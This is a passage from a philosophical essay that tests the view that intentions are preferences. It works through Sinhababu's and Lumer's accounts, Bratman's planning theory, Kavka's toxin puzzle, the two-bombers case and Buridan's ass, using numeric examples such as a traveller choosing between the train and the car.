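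Motivational force is the strength of the desire multiplied by the rise in probability that the agent expects from doing *B*. When other desires oppose the action, the person has the intention only if the force in favour exceeds the force against. The third condition therefore involves a comparison, although the agent need not make one. A revised version from 2017, which Tolvanen also quotes, explicitly adds that the desire and belief must combine. For example, someone may want to get into her house and know where the spare key is, but not yet have connected the two.

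The second condition requires only that the action would make *p* more likely, so people can intend what they think very improbable. Sinhababu's example is a basketball player who throws from behind the halfway line as time runs out. His teammates would be upset to hear that he hadn't intended the ball to go in. A person can also intend to do something while believing that she is not doing it. A wizard convinces a fidgety girl that whenever she intends to bounce in her chair, she will sit still and it will only seem to her that she is bouncing. To save herself from a demon that never eats people who are bouncing, she starts to bounce on purpose, while 99 per cent sure that she isn't bouncing. If she intends to bounce, Audi and Davis are wrong to require the belief.

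Sinhababu offers these conditions as sufficient for intending and as a description of how human intentions work, not as a definition of the word "intention". He allows that artificial intelligences, aliens and angels might have intentions made of something else. So his account could support the claim that such desires and beliefs are enough for agency, but not the claim that they are necessary.

### Lumer's search for the right state

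The formulas so far rest mostly on intuitions about cases. Lumer (2005), in *Intentions Are Optimality Beliefs*, objects that such arguments confuse what the word "intention" means with what intentions are like. Following an idea of Myles Brand's, he defines intentions by their function, then uses empirical facts to find which kind of mental state performs it.

The definition describes an action-generating mechanism, which has a mental part and an executing part. The executing part can produce a range of behaviours, and the mental part can have attitudes towards them. Attitudes of a certain type, Φ, fairly reliably cause the behaviour that they are about, and provide its set point, much as the temperature on a thermostat's dial provides the target for the heating. Intentions are, by definition, the attitudes of type Φ. Lumer then lists nine facts about human intentions that any theory of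 Φ has to accommodate:

1. People have intentions for the present and for the future.
2. Intentions can be general, conditional or disjunctive as well as simple.
3. Deliberation often passes seamlessly into an intention, and new deliberation can dissolve an old one.
4. Intentions settle, to a certain degree, what the person will do.
5. Some intentions are firmer than others.
6. Forming an intention is an event, but the intention is then a disposition that can guide behaviour unconsciously.
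7. People intend small actions such as scratching themselves and large ones such as writing a book, and often intend the small ones as parts of the large.
8. The deliberation that precedes an intention weighs advantages and disadvantages.
9. When people get down to specific movements, they try to single out exactly one option, because otherwise the executing part would have to "decide" by itself.

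The ninth condition does not apply to broader goals. Someone facing double doors who doesn't know which way they open may push one and pull the other, knowing that only one attempt can succeed. Her two goals are incompatible, but the hand movements she chooses are consistent with each other.

Lumer first considers theories on which an intention is a belief that an action has some property *F*. *F* might be that the action will happen, that society requires it, that it leads to an aim, or that it satisfies a need. All of these theories meet the first seven conditions fairly easily, since beliefs can be about the future, can be conditional, can be more or less firm, and can last while nobody is thinking about them. They fail the eighth because the traveller can find out whether she will take the train, or whether a rule requires her to, without weighing its advantages against the car's. The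 last three candidates for *F* also fail the ninth condition, because norms, aims and needs usually leave several options open.

Bratman and Mele hold the remaining rival view, that intentions are a distinct kind of attitude. Lumer finds that this view has difficulties with the first three, seventh and eighth conditions, above all with the move from deliberation to intention. A defender could add that deliberation ends in a judgement that one option is best, and that this judgement produces the intention. Lumer replies that the judgement could then itself do what the intention is supposed to do, so the extra state would be superfluous. He hypothesizes instead that an intention *is* the belief that an action is optimal among the open alternatives the agent is considering. On this hypothesis, the belief stops being an intention once the action is over or the agent believes it is. So a traveller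 who still thinks on Wednesday, after the trip, that the train was the best choice no longer intends to take it.

The eighth condition is a fact about deliberation, and it counts against a theory of *intention* only if the intention must have the same content as the deliberation. Someone who thinks that a judgement about the best option causes a separate intention can agree that people weigh advantages. Lumer concedes that the difficulties for such theories are not insurmountable in every case, so his argument against them is one from economy.

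The nine conditions also give more support to the idea that an intention involves a comparison than to the idea that it involves a belief. Mulligan describes an impression that one thing is better than another, which need not be a judgement. Such an impression would follow naturally from weighing options and would single out one of them as well as a belief would. Audi's combination of an expectation with a strongest want might do the same, but Lumer mentions it in a footnote without testing it against the conditions.

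Audi suggested to Lumer that very young children may intend things before they have the concept of an optimum. Lumer replies that in the simplest case the child need only believe that an action has some advantage over staying as she is. Another objection is that some people seem to believe an action is best without feeling moved to do it, or, in weakness of will, while intentionally doing something else. Lumer responds by distinguishing two optimality beliefs that rely on different standards of desirability, and he counts only one of these beliefs as the intention. This reply works only if he can identify the relevant standard without checking what the person does. He says that a full answer needs a theory of what people desire for its own sake, which he does not give in the paper.

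### The evidence from decision research

Lumer's empirical case draws on psychologists and economists who study decisions. Most of them hold that people maximise something, though they disagree about what. Herbert Simon's rival theory of satisficing holds that people stop searching when they find a good enough option. Lumer argues that the two views are largely compatible. Somebody who takes the fourth flat she sees may believe that it is quite good and the best of the four, but that there is probably a better one somewhere. She has satisficed, but she still chose what she thought best among the options she was considering. It would be strange if she had taken the fourth flat while thinking the second one better.

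She may also have judged that more searching would not be worth the effort. Lumer calls it reflexive optimising when an agent compares acting now with deliberating further. He can use this to handle the job offer without Ridge's extra desire. The woman ranks the job above the other jobs, but she ranks another night's thought above stopping now. The preference analysis can adopt this suggestion, provided the comparison is between thinking longer and ceasing to think. If it were between thinking longer and *deciding* now, the theory would be explaining a decision by a preference about decisions.

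The research on what people maximise is less helpful to him. Lumer reports that experiments have repeatedly refuted expected utility as a description of human choice, and that its more elaborate successors, including Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, do not predict better in normal cases. These models also treat desires and beliefs as inputs and actions as outputs, and leave out intentions. Most people would not understand the formulas that are supposed to describe their deliberation.

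Lumer therefore turns to studies that trace what people think about while they choose. People looking for a flat may begin by discarding every one above a certain rent. They may also pick whatever does best on the most important dimension, or compare options in pairs. In the simplest strategy, they take the first option that comes to mind with something in its favour and nothing seriously against it. Their strategy depends partly on how difficult and important the choice is, and they sometimes switch halfway through. Lumer concludes that each strategy has its own criterion of what is best, and that people choose among strategies by a more basic criterion. He says he can only speculate about that basic criterion, because he knows of no research on it.

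These findings support the claim that deliberation usually involves comparing options, even if the only alternative is doing nothing. They give much weaker support to the claim that it ends in a belief about what is best, and almost none to the claim that this belief is the intention. Lumer admits that people rarely think explicitly "this would be the best", and he supposes that the belief is often implicit. He adds that people need only proceed *as if* they were following the criteria he describes. But economists could say the same of the formulas he rejected for not describing what goes on in people's minds. A record of someone ruling out expensive flats is equally consistent with deliberation ending in a belief, in a preference that is not a belief, or in a separate intention.

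### When the traveller intends to take the train

Suppose the traveller compares the train and the car on Sunday night and ranks the train first, but wants to see on Monday whether the train drivers are going on strike. At noon on Monday she hears that they aren't, so she stops thinking about the choice and expects to take the train. On all six accounts, she now intends to take it, but the accounts differ on whether she already intended to on Sunday night.

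| Account | Where a comparison enters | Does she intend to take the train on Sunday night? |
|---|---|---|
| Audi (1973) | Her want has to be stronger than incompatible wants | Yes, if she thinks she will probably take it |
| Davis (1984) | Nowhere in the formula | Yes, if she already believes that she will take it because of her desire |
| Davidson (1978) | In the judgement, if "desirable" means "best" | Yes, if her judgement is already unconditional |
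| Ridge (1998) | Her desire has to be stronger than incompatible desires | No, because she wants to deliberate further |
| Sinhababu | The force for going has to exceed the force against | Only if she would set off without more reasoning on believing that it was time |
| Lumer | In what she believes | Yes, unless waiting for the news is among the options she compares |

Only Lumer's theory and Davidson's, as Speaks reads it, identify the intention with an attitude that ranks one action above another. Audi and Ridge compare the strengths of two wants, but they don't require the traveller to compare anything, so their accounts are preference analyses only if wanting one thing more than another is itself a preference. Sinhababu's account is further from a preference analysis, and Davis's is the furthest.

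The accounts also differ over what else she intends when she takes the train. On Sinhababu's account, she can intend to arrive on time, and she still could if her chance of being on time were 0.1, as long as taking the train made it more likely. On Audi's formula, she can intend this only while she thinks she will probably be on time. Davis requires her to believe that she will be on time, and she may not believe this when there is a one in five chance that she'll be late.

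On Lumer's theory, the expected values also don't determine what she intends. If she uses one of the simpler strategies and picks whatever is most likely to be on time, she will judge the car best, because its probability of being on time is 0.9 and the train's is 0.8, and she will intend to drive. She would rank the train first only if she gave some weight to how much she dislikes driving.

### What the reduction gains

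A theory on which intentions are a further kind of mental state has to explain what turns the traveller's conclusion that the train is better into an intention to take it, and why this normally happens. The preference analysis doesn't have to explain this, because on that analysis her conclusion is the intention.

Lumer's theory also makes conditional intentions simpler. On Sunday she may conclude that the car is best if there is a strike. When she hears of a strike, it follows logically that the car is best, and on this theory, by concluding that, she comes to intend to drive. Someone who treats intention as a separate state has to explain why she normally comes to intend to drive, since this does not follow logically from her intending to drive if there is a strike and believing that there is one.

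Sinhababu's account is stronger on motivation. It uses the same desire to explain why people act and why they usually know what they are doing, since desires direct our attention to whatever would satisfy them. For example, he kicks the wall in time with his music while writing a paper. His desire to write makes him aware that he is writing, but he may not notice the kicking until a colleague thumps on the other side. Kieran Setiya had objected that desire and belief could not explain why people who act intentionally believe that they are acting. Sinhababu's account explains why they usually believe this without adding a special state of intention.

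A defender of the preference analysis would like a single attitude both to conclude the deliberation and to move the agent. In the traveller's case, the attitude that concludes her deliberation may not be the one that moves her. Being on time rather than late is worth 8 to her whichever way she goes. Apart from that, the train is worth 2 to her and the car 1. If these are the strengths of her desires, and she would get none of this by staying at home, the force towards the train is 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 8.4 and the force towards the car is 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2, the same as the expected values.

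But Sinhababu also holds that vividly imagining what we desire makes the desire more intense. Let *s* be the strength of her desire to be on time. The force is 2 + 0.8*s* for the train and 1 + 0.9*s* for the car, so the two are equal when *s* is 10. If on Monday night she vividly pictures herself walking into the meeting on time, and this raises *s* to 12, the force is 11.6 for the train and 11.8 for the car. She may still judge, if asked, that the train is better on the whole. On Lumer's theory she intends to take the train as long as that judgement is the one that counts, while on Sinhababu's she no longer does.

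## Whether a preference can do the work of a plan

An intention that disappears because someone pictured a meeting too vividly is little use for planning the rest of the week. If the traveller is going by train on Tuesday, she can lend her car to a neighbour and tell a colleague when to meet her at the station. As Bratman argued in *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), people are planning creatures, who settle some questions in advance so that they can coordinate what they do later. He developed this into a full theory in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), arguing that intentions are a distinct kind of state that no combination of desires and beliefs can replace.

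### What an intention does before anyone acts on it

In the book, Bratman gives the example of a trip to the Tanner library at noon. He may want to go more than he wants to do anything else and still be seriously considering taking the afternoon off for a concert. If he intends to go, he has settled the question and won't reopen it unless something relevant comes up. The intention also leads him to reason about means. Once he intends to take a bus, for example, he looks at the timetable and forms an intention to take a particular one.

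Intentions also have to fit together. Bratman can rationally want to play basketball today and want to finish a paper today while knowing that he can't do both, but he can't rationally intend both. He calls a person's intentions strongly consistent if she could carry them all out in a world where her beliefs are true. This requirement is practical, since people make plans largely to coordinate, and they can't do that with a plan that nobody could carry out.

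A preference need not do what a plan does. A woman who ranks a new job first but wants to sleep on it hasn't decided to take it, so it would be premature for her to look for a flat near the office. Preferences can't conflict as freely as desires, but this limit applies only to options a person has compared. Sinhababu describes a man, Tim, who intends to stay at a film from six to eight and also to be at a restaurant at seven. Tim may have preferred the film to an evening at home, and the restaurant to cooking, without ever comparing the film with the restaurant.

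A defender of the preference analysis can reply that once Tim notices the clash, each plan becomes an alternative to the other, and he can't rank both first. Until he notices, his plans clash on any theory. This seems a good reply about how plans fit together, at least when there are only two. It doesn't explain how intentions settle what to do or why they resist reconsideration.

### When driving becomes slightly better

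Suppose the traveller has decided on the train, and on Monday afternoon a friend offers to lend her a more comfortable car. This makes driving worth 0.3 more to her whether or not she arrives on time, so its expected value rises from 8.2 to 0.9 × 9.3 + 0.1 × 1.3 = 8.5. The train is still worth 8.4. If she prefers whichever option has the higher expected value, her preference has reversed, and the preference analysis implies that she no longer intends to take the train. Yet she could reasonably thank her friend and keep her plan to take the train without reconsidering it.

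How serious this is depends on whether she does the sum again when she hears the offer. If she doesn't, her ranking from Sunday is still in place, and only the ranking she would have if she thought about it has changed. A judged preference, like a belief, can last until the person revises it. Sinhababu says something similar about attitudes in general. People don't usually reconsider their beliefs without prompting, so he thinks reopening a question needs a special explanation, while leaving it closed does not.

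Now suppose she does the sum, sees that driving is ahead by 0.1, and takes the train anyway. She is following her plan against her preference, but it is less clear that she is being reasonable. If her colleague would have to change his arrangements, that counts against driving, and she should include it in the comparison. If there are no such considerations, it is hard to see why she should do what she now thinks slightly worse because she used to think it slightly better. Tenenbaum argues in *Minimalism about Intention* that there is no good justification for a requirement to persist in an intention. He thinks his arguments leave room, at most, for a requirement not to *reconsider* it, which would rest on the limits of human beings rather than on the nature of intention.

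Tenenbaum quotes Richard Holton's 2009 description of those limits. Information is scarce and reasoning takes time, so it makes sense to decide once and store the decision until it is time to act. If the traveller would lose 0.2 in time and worry by thinking again, she would lose more than the 0.1 she stands to gain. Lumer's idea that people weigh further thought against stopping could turn this into a preference for not reconsidering. But she can't know that the gain is only 0.1 until she has done the calculation, and by then she has already lost the 0.2.

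A habit of leaving settled questions alone would help her, and that habit is not a comparison of the train with the car. I think this is the strongest part of Bratman's case. A defender of the preference analysis can accept that people have this habit and that it keeps their preferences stable, but then preference alone doesn't explain why intentions last.

The stability of intentions is harder to explain on theories where the strongest desire wins, because desires can change in strength without any reconsideration. Sinhababu accepts that intentions can change this way. In one of his examples, Tanya switches between vodka and tequila several times on her way to the bar. In another, Susie has firmly decided to leave Robert, who steals her money, but she changes her mind when he pleads with her, even though she knew exactly how he would do it. Sinhababu says that stable intentions consist of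 stable desires, and that Bratman has trouble explaining why some intentions are so much less stable than others. This is plausible about Susie. But the traveller's desires for the train and the car were only 0.2 apart, so any change of mood could change what she intends, and she could hardly rely on her intention enough to lend anyone her car.

### Ruling things out and working out the means

Sinhababu argues that people's beliefs about their own future keep them from forming conflicting intentions. An intention usually comes with a belief that one will act on it. If Mike believes that he will be at the library at noon, he won't make plans to be elsewhere then, just as he can't intend to issue a papal bull at noon if he believes that he won't be Pope. Sinhababu prefers this explanation to Ridge's, which appeals to a desire not to deliberate any more, because he thinks such a desire would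 make a person watch her own mind for signs of deliberation, whereas people normally just stop deliberating.

Bratman describes a case that this view has trouble explaining. He intends to stop at a bookshop on the way home, but he knows how absent-minded he becomes on his bike, so he doesn't believe that he will stop. It would still be odd of him to promise to be home so early that he couldn't stop there. Sinhababu could say that Bratman wants to stop and sees that the promise would prevent it. But Bratman would have the same motive for not promising if he wanted to stop and hadn't yet decided whether to.

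To explain the search for means, Sinhababu again appeals to the way desires direct attention. This explains why the traveller looks up trains, but it would also lead us to expect her to look up car parks, because her desire to drive is nearly as strong. If she doesn't, that must be because she believes she won't be driving, so the explanation depends on the same belief.

Lumer uses a distinction from the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer. A *goal intention* fixes the goal but leaves open how to reach it, while an *implementation intention* specifies the action in enough detail for the system that controls movement. On Monday, the traveller has the goal intention of going by train, and on Tuesday morning she has the implementation intention of walking through a particular door to the platform. Only the implementation intention leads directly to action. The goal intention provides a fixed point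 for further deliberation, which is much of what Bratman wanted from a plan.

The preference analysis could accommodate this distinction by saying that people rank broad options first and then rank ways of carrying out the top-ranked one. But the traveller's ranking of the train above the car can guide her thinking about tickets only if she treats that ranking as fixed while she thinks about them, which is what Bratman means by settling. So Lumer has shown where planning takes place, but not how a ranking could serve as a plan.

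Mintoff briefly makes four complaints about reductive accounts. He says they conflict with what we have long accepted about how judgement depends on evidence, how reconsideration depends on new information, and how preference depends on judging one thing preferable. He also says some of these accounts attribute overly complex motives to people. He defends these complaints in an earlier paper on Buridan's ass, the animal stuck between two equally good piles of hay.

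The complaint about evidence applies most naturally to Audi and Davis, who require the agent to believe that she will act. If she comes to believe this simply by making up her mind, we can fairly ask what her evidence is. The preference analysis doesn't require this belief. The complaint about motives seems to fit Ridge's desire not to deliberate better than it fits a plain ranking. On the complaint about reconsideration, Sinhababu can point to Susie, who reconsiders without learning anything new. The remaining complaint is the most serious for the preference analysis, since someone who decides between two equally good options seems to intend one of them without judging it preferable.

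### Two targets

Bratman also argues that what someone does intentionally can differ from what she intends. Suppose a player guides a missile towards a target in a video game. The game is difficult and she doubts she will succeed, but she is skilled and hits the target in the way she was trying to, so she hits it intentionally. Now suppose she plays two such games at once, one with each hand, and hits target 1 but misses target 2. She still hits target 1 intentionally.

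In the last version, she gets a reward for hitting either target, but she knows that she can't hit both, because the machines shut down if she is about to do so. She decides that trying for both gives her the best chance of a reward, and she hits target 1. Bratman says that she hits it intentionally. What he calls the Simple View holds that anyone who does something intentionally intends to do it, so she must have intended to hit target 1. Since she was trying just as hard for target 2, she must have intended to hit that too. Having both intentions is inconsistent with her beliefs, which would make her irrational, but her strategy is sensible. Bratman concludes that she intended neither hit and that the Simple View is false.

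Bratman argues that she intentionally hit target 1, not just *one of the targets*. She guided each missile separately by watching its own target, and she stopped trying for target 1 because she saw that she had hit it. He agrees that if she had fired a single shot in the direction of both, all she would have done intentionally is hit one of them.

The preference analysis is a version of the Simple View, since its conditions for acting intentionally include its conditions for intending. Suppose the reward for hitting either target is worth 12, and a player who tries for both has a 0.25 chance of hitting target 1, a 0.25 chance of hitting target 2 and a 0.5 chance of getting nothing. If hitting target 2 counts as an alternative to hitting target 1, she is indifferent between them. She then intends neither hit, as Bratman says, but the analysis also implies that if she hits target 1, she doesn't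 hit it intentionally.

The result changes if the only alternative is *not hitting target 1*. Hitting it is worth 12. If she doesn't hit it, she has a 0.25/0.75 = 1/3 chance of having hit target 2, so not hitting it is worth 4. She therefore prefers hitting target 1 to not hitting it, and for the same reason she has the corresponding preference about target 2. On the analysis, she now hits target 1 intentionally, but she also intends to hit both targets.

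Locke and Edwards had this second comparison in mind, since they compared an action with its absence. Understood this way, the preference analysis may be all right as an account of volition. Bratman allows that the player might *will* each hit, since nobody has shown that volitions must be consistent in the way that intentions must. He concludes only that such volitions are not intentions. To keep the preference analysis for intentions as well, one could apply it to what the player does with her hands. She prefers guiding both missiles to guiding one, so she intends to guide both. Her hit is then intentional because she was guiding one of the missiles towards that target. This is close to Bratman's own proposal that anyone who acts intentionally must intend *something*, but not necessarily the thing she does intentionally.

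Some philosophers think that the player does intend both hits. Núñez (2020), in *An alternative norm of intention consistency*, reports several of their reasons, including that trying to do something implies intending to do it. He offers a norm they could accept, on which it is irrational to intend two things if you believe that *intending* one would prevent the other. The player doesn't believe this, because she isn't confident that intending to hit a target means she will hit it. The traveller does believe it about the train and the car, since she expects that if she intends to drive, she will drive.

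*A Preface Paradox for Intention* (Goldstein 2016) describes Susan, who wants to visit twenty cathedrals in Europe but can afford only nineteen tickets. She is quite sure that a strike or a special event will keep her out of one of them, so she plans all twenty visits. Goldstein thinks she is rational, although she knows she can't carry out all her intentions. The claim that she only intends to *try* to visit each cathedral is less plausible than a similar claim about two targets. Susan can likewise prefer visiting each cathedral to missing it without preferring to pay for all twenty. If Goldstein is right, intentions are more like preferences in this respect than Bratman thought.

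### Two bombers

Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* describes another pair of cases from Bratman. Terror Bomber and Strategic Bomber both want to weaken the enemy. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school, killing children and terrorising the population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant. In the usual version, he knows the explosion will also kill the children in a school next door. He goes ahead, but he doesn't intend their deaths.

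Let weakening the enemy be worth 100 to each man and the children's deaths cost him 30. Neither expects the children to escape, but their escape would matter differently to each of them:

| What happens | Terror Bomber | Strategic Bomber |
|---|---|---|
| He bombs and the children die | 70 | 70 |
| He bombs and the children escape | 0 | 100 |
| He does not bomb | 0 | 0 |

Each bomber thinks he can either bomb and kill the children or not bomb, and each prefers the first option by 70 to 0. If the preference analysis is based only on how they rank these options, it implies that either both intend to kill the children or neither does.

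The roles Bratman gives intention distinguish Terror Bomber from Strategic Bomber. If Terror Bomber learned that the children had moved, he would try to find out where they had gone. He would also avoid any other operation that might cause the enemy to evacuate them. Strategic Bomber has no reason to do either, and might welcome an evacuation.

The preference analysis can also distinguish Terror Bomber from Strategic Bomber, but only by using the middle row of the table. Given that he bombs, Terror Bomber prefers that the children die, while Strategic Bomber prefers that they escape. These are preferences *that* something be so, which the analysis set aside at the start in favour of preferences between actions. It needs them to explain what an agent aims at in doing what he prefers. Sinhababu's account does this more easily, because on his view a person intends each event in the chain that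 he expects to lead to his goal. The deaths are part of Terror Bomber's chain but not of Strategic Bomber's.

Di Nucci, in *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect*, complains that the example says too little about the two men's psychologies to explain why Terror Bomber sets out to kill the children at all if both men have the same causal beliefs. In the table, they have different beliefs about whether the deaths would help, which avoids this problem. Di Nucci mainly objects to using the example to explain why terror bombing is morally worse, and that objection doesn't matter for the present question.

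Another difficulty is that a person may do something intentionally without intending to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* takes an example from Anscombe in which a man is paid to pump water into a house and carries on after he realises that the water is poisoned. According to the encyclopedia, he poisons the people inside intentionally, though he didn't intend to. Perhaps Strategic Bomber kills the children intentionally in the same sense. If so, Strategic Bomber and the player with two targets both do something intentionally that they don't intend, and the four conditions of the preference analysis don't allow for that.

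### Lumer against Mele

Even if preferences alone can't do all this, Lumer thinks that adding a separate state to do it would be the opposite mistake. According to his two-function thesis, a full implementation intention must have both the volitive and the executive function. This rules out the states of his order-obeying creatures as well as wants that never move anyone. He argues that we value action because in it a person, with her preferences and beliefs, controls some part of the world, which takes both functions.

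As Lumer makes clear, this is an argument for using the word "intention" in a certain way. Someone interested only in what guides behaviour could use it differently. Still, the thesis fits the preference analysis well, because a preference expresses what the agent wants, and if it also produces the action, it has both functions.

Lumer objects that Bratman's intentions "come out of nothing", because they are not preferences or desires and have no logical connection with them. This is too harsh, since Bratman discusses at length how people reason their way to intentions. But the objection does raise the question of why judging an action best usually leads someone to intend it. Mele answers that such judgements cause the corresponding intentions by default. Lumer also argues that a separate state of intention is superfluous, since evolution could have let the judgement control the action directly.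 He considers this argument to be of medium strength, because living things sometimes have features they don't need.

Mele's view has a good deal in its favour. Lumer assumes that on this view the judgement would *completely* control the intention, but Mele says only that it does so by default. This leaves room for the woman who judges the job best and hasn't yet decided to take it. The two states may also need different properties. A judgement about what is best should change with new information, while whatever guides a plan needs to stay stable long enough for other people to rely on it, and a single state could not do both well. When the traveller's friend offers her the better car, for example, she can revise her judgement of driving to 8.5 without changing her plan.

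Lumer's second argument is that if the judgement causes the separate state, then the judgement is already executive, and forming the separate state is just the first step of carrying it out. But if causing an executive state is enough to make something executive, then the evidence that caused the judgement is executive too. Lumer would probably answer that the judgement is special because it is the last step in making up one's mind. Mele denies that it is the last step, since he thinks a person who has judged an action best may still have to decide to do it.

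Lumer also considers what we should call the intention if Mele is right about the psychology. He favours the judgement, provided that it directly causes the executive state. This gives an odd result if the traveller changes her judgement on Monday but still boards the train on Tuesday. She boards it on purpose, but she no longer judges the train best, so she has no judgement that could be her intention. A better definition, which Lumer also considers, is that her intention is the executive state her earlier judgement produced.

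### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) presents the best-known problem about intending without preferring. An eccentric billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. If you have that intention at midnight, the money will be in your account hours before you are due to drink, and you are free to change your mind and keep the money without drinking.

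Suppose the money is worth 100 to you and the illness costs 5. If you intend to drink and then do, you end up with 95. If you intend to drink but don't, you end up with 100, and if you do neither, you get 0. Somers (2010), in *Kavka's toxin puzzle*, separates two steps in the reasoning. First, by the afternoon you have either won the money or you haven't, so drinking can only make things worse. Second, if you know tonight that you won't drink, it seems you can't intend to.

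The preference analysis gives this result immediately. You prefer *intending* to drink to not intending to, by at least 95. But you never prefer *drinking* to not drinking, so you don't intend to drink. An intention seems to depend on how you rank the action itself, however much you would gain from having the intention. This would be surprising if people could produce intentions in themselves whenever they would benefit from having them.

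Other theories can explain it too, though. Mele (1992), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, begins from a popular account on which people ordinarily base their intentions on reasons to do what they intend. If you have no reason to drink, you have no such basis for intending to drink. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* describes a similar diagnosis, associated with Pamela Hieronymi and Nishi Shah, on which the million dollars is the wrong kind of reason for the intention because it isn't a reason to drink. Morauta (2010) argues that some reasons to intend are not reasons to act. If so, you could have an excellent reason to intend to drink and still be unable to form the intention. The puzzle therefore supports some link between intending and ranking the action, but it doesn't show that they are the same thing.

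The matter is less clear when the stakes are smaller. Mintoff discusses Howard Sobel's example, in which someone offers you a nickel now if you now intend to hand him a red pencil in five minutes. You keep the nickel whether or not you hand over the pencil. Mintoff thinks a rational person could form this intention, although handing over the pencil is a slight bother. A defender of the preference analysis can say that most people also like to do what they have decided to do. If that is worth 0.1 to you and the bother has a disvalue of 0.05, you prefer to hand over the pencil. But 0.1 is not enough to make you prefer to drink the toxin, which has a disvalue of 5.

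David Gauthier thought it could be rational to drink. In a 1994 passage that Mintoff quotes, he says that people's lives sometimes go better if they can commit themselves to an action that will not be the best one when the time comes. On his view, it is rational to make the commitment and keep it, provided you expect to do better than if you had made none. On the numbers above, drinking leaves you with 95, whereas you would have had 0 without the commitment. Sobel compares this to magic, since adopting an intention is supposed to make an action rational "just like that". Mele also criticises Gauthier's answer in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle* (1996).

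A defender of the preference analysis might side with Gauthier and say that at midnight you compare whole courses of action. If you think that you can't intend to drink while expecting not to, only two courses are open to you, and you prefer intending and drinking (95) to doing neither (0). But once the money has arrived, you can keep it without drinking, and you prefer that to drinking by 5, as you can foresee at midnight. To win the money, you would need to stick to the midnight ranking after the options have changed, and your afternoon ranking gives you no reason to.

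Sobel suggests that some people might be able to make themselves unable to do anything else by sheer force of will, as if handcuffing themselves to a stove. Mintoff replies that this inability isn't an intention, because it doesn't involve favouring the action and nobody reasons from it about how to carry the action out. So even someone who could do this to herself wouldn't have earned the million.

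Holton's idea of a *resolution* suggests a different answer. A resolution is an intention someone forms to resist inclinations she expects to have later. Suppose a woman decides at night to go running at six. She knows that at six she will rank staying in bed above running, and that by nine she will be glad if she went. It makes sense for her not to reconsider at six, when she is likely to get it wrong. But these reasons for leaving a decision alone don't apply to the toxin case. Unlike the runner, the person with the vial has no earlier preference to protect, because she never preferred to drink. Thinking again takes no effort, there is nothing new to find out, and if she refuses to drink in the afternoon, she won't regret it the next morning.

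## Acting without a preference and acting against one

In the toxin puzzle, people fail to intend something because they never rank it first, but in everyday life people seem to do things on purpose without ranking them first. A shopper takes one of two identical tins of soup. A smoker thinks it would be better to leave the last cigarette in the packet, but lights it. Condition 3 of the preference analysis seems to fail in both cases, because neither person prefers what she does to every alternative she is considering. The cases are therefore possible counterexamples to the identity claim, on which every intention is a preference. They don't show that an agent could do without the capacity to compare actions, since both people have it.

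### Two dates

Al-Ghazali, a theologian who died in 1111, imagined a hungry man who can take only one of two dates that are equally beautiful, equally near and equally easy to reach. Al-Ghazali thought it obvious that the man would take one, through a quality "the nature of which is to differentiate between two similar things". *Intention and Normative Belief* (Chislenko 2016) explains that al-Ghazali was attacking the idea that God needs a sufficient reason for whatever he does. In the more famous version, an ass starves midway between two equal bundles of hay. The ass is named after the fourteenth-century philosopher John Buridan, though it does not appear in his writings.

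Some philosophers accepted that the ass would die, and Spinoza granted that a man in the same position would die too. Leibniz thought that the ass would starve if the case were possible, but he denied that it was, because nobody could cut the universe into two halves exactly alike. He thought some difference, perhaps too small to notice, would always send the ass one way. Edwards likewise held that a mind in perfect equilibrium wills nothing. But an unnoticed difference might lead the man to eat without giving him a preference he could stand by. Chislenko says that if the man found himself believing that he should take the left date and could see no reason for it, he could give the belief up and be back where he started.

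The modern terms for this subject come from Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser's "Picking and Choosing" (1977). They define *choosing* as selecting an option because one prefers it to the alternatives, and *picking* as selecting an option when one prefers none of them. Their example of picking is a shopper who has ruled out the dented tins of soup and the ones at the back of the shelf, and is left with at least two that she can't tell apart in quality. In *The Concept of Picking*, Stone also distinguishes picking from acting on a hunch, acting on a brute desire and tossing a coin. He argues that picking needs a different kind of justification from choosing.

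Let *L* be taking the left date, *R* taking the right one and *N* taking neither. The man is indifferent between *L* and *R*, and prefers each of them to *N*. Under condition 3, he intends *L* only if *L* ≻ *R*, so he doesn't intend to take the left date. If the condition required only that an intended action be no worse than the alternatives, he would intend both *L* and *R* while knowing that he can have only one date.

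The natural reply is that a man who takes the left of two dates without preferring it still prefers taking a date to taking none, and so intends to take a date. Whatever sends his hand to the left only determines how he carries out that intention. People don't usually prefer one exact way of raising an arm to slightly different ones, yet they still seem to raise it on purpose. The reply seems right about most cases of choosing without a preference. A shopper who reads her list while reaching for the soup may intend only to get a tin.

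But people sometimes do single out one of the options. Suppose the dates are a short walk away in opposite directions, and the man tells a friend to meet him at the one on the left. Bratman makes the same point about someone choosing between two equally attractive bookshops. To coordinate with her, I need to know which shop she intends to visit, and knowing that she likes both equally won't help me. The man's preference for a date over no date can't be his intention to take the one on the left, since he would have the same preference if he were walking to the one on the right.

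### Breaking the tie

Davidson answered Bratman that people in this position find some outside reason for a preference. They might flip a coin, and then prefer whichever option it indicated. Nicholas Rescher, in "Choice without Preference" (1959), thought random selection the only reasonable procedure, and suggested adopting a policy such as always taking the first option mentioned. In *God's problem of multiple choice* (2006), Strickland argues for what Otto Neurath called an "auxiliary motive", an extra reason for acting that a person brings in when the merits of the options don't decide the matter.

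These devices tend to reproduce the problem. Before the man can use a coin, he has to decide whether heads stands for the left date or the right one, and he has no more reason to match them one way than the other. A policy of taking the first option mentioned has the same problem, since taking the last would do just as well. Rescher allowed that the human mind can itself act as the randomising instrument. Chislenko replies that if it can, the man might as well use it to pick a date directly, without a policy.

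Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser suggested, more simply, that one's attention typically falls haphazardly on one of the options, and nothing stops one from taking it, since none of the others is more attractive. A defender of the preference analysis can turn this into a preference. Suppose each date is worth 10 to the man, and moving his attention to the other date and starting again would subtract 0.01. Once his attention rests on the left date, taking it is worth 10 and taking the other is worth 9.99, so he now strictly prefers the left one.

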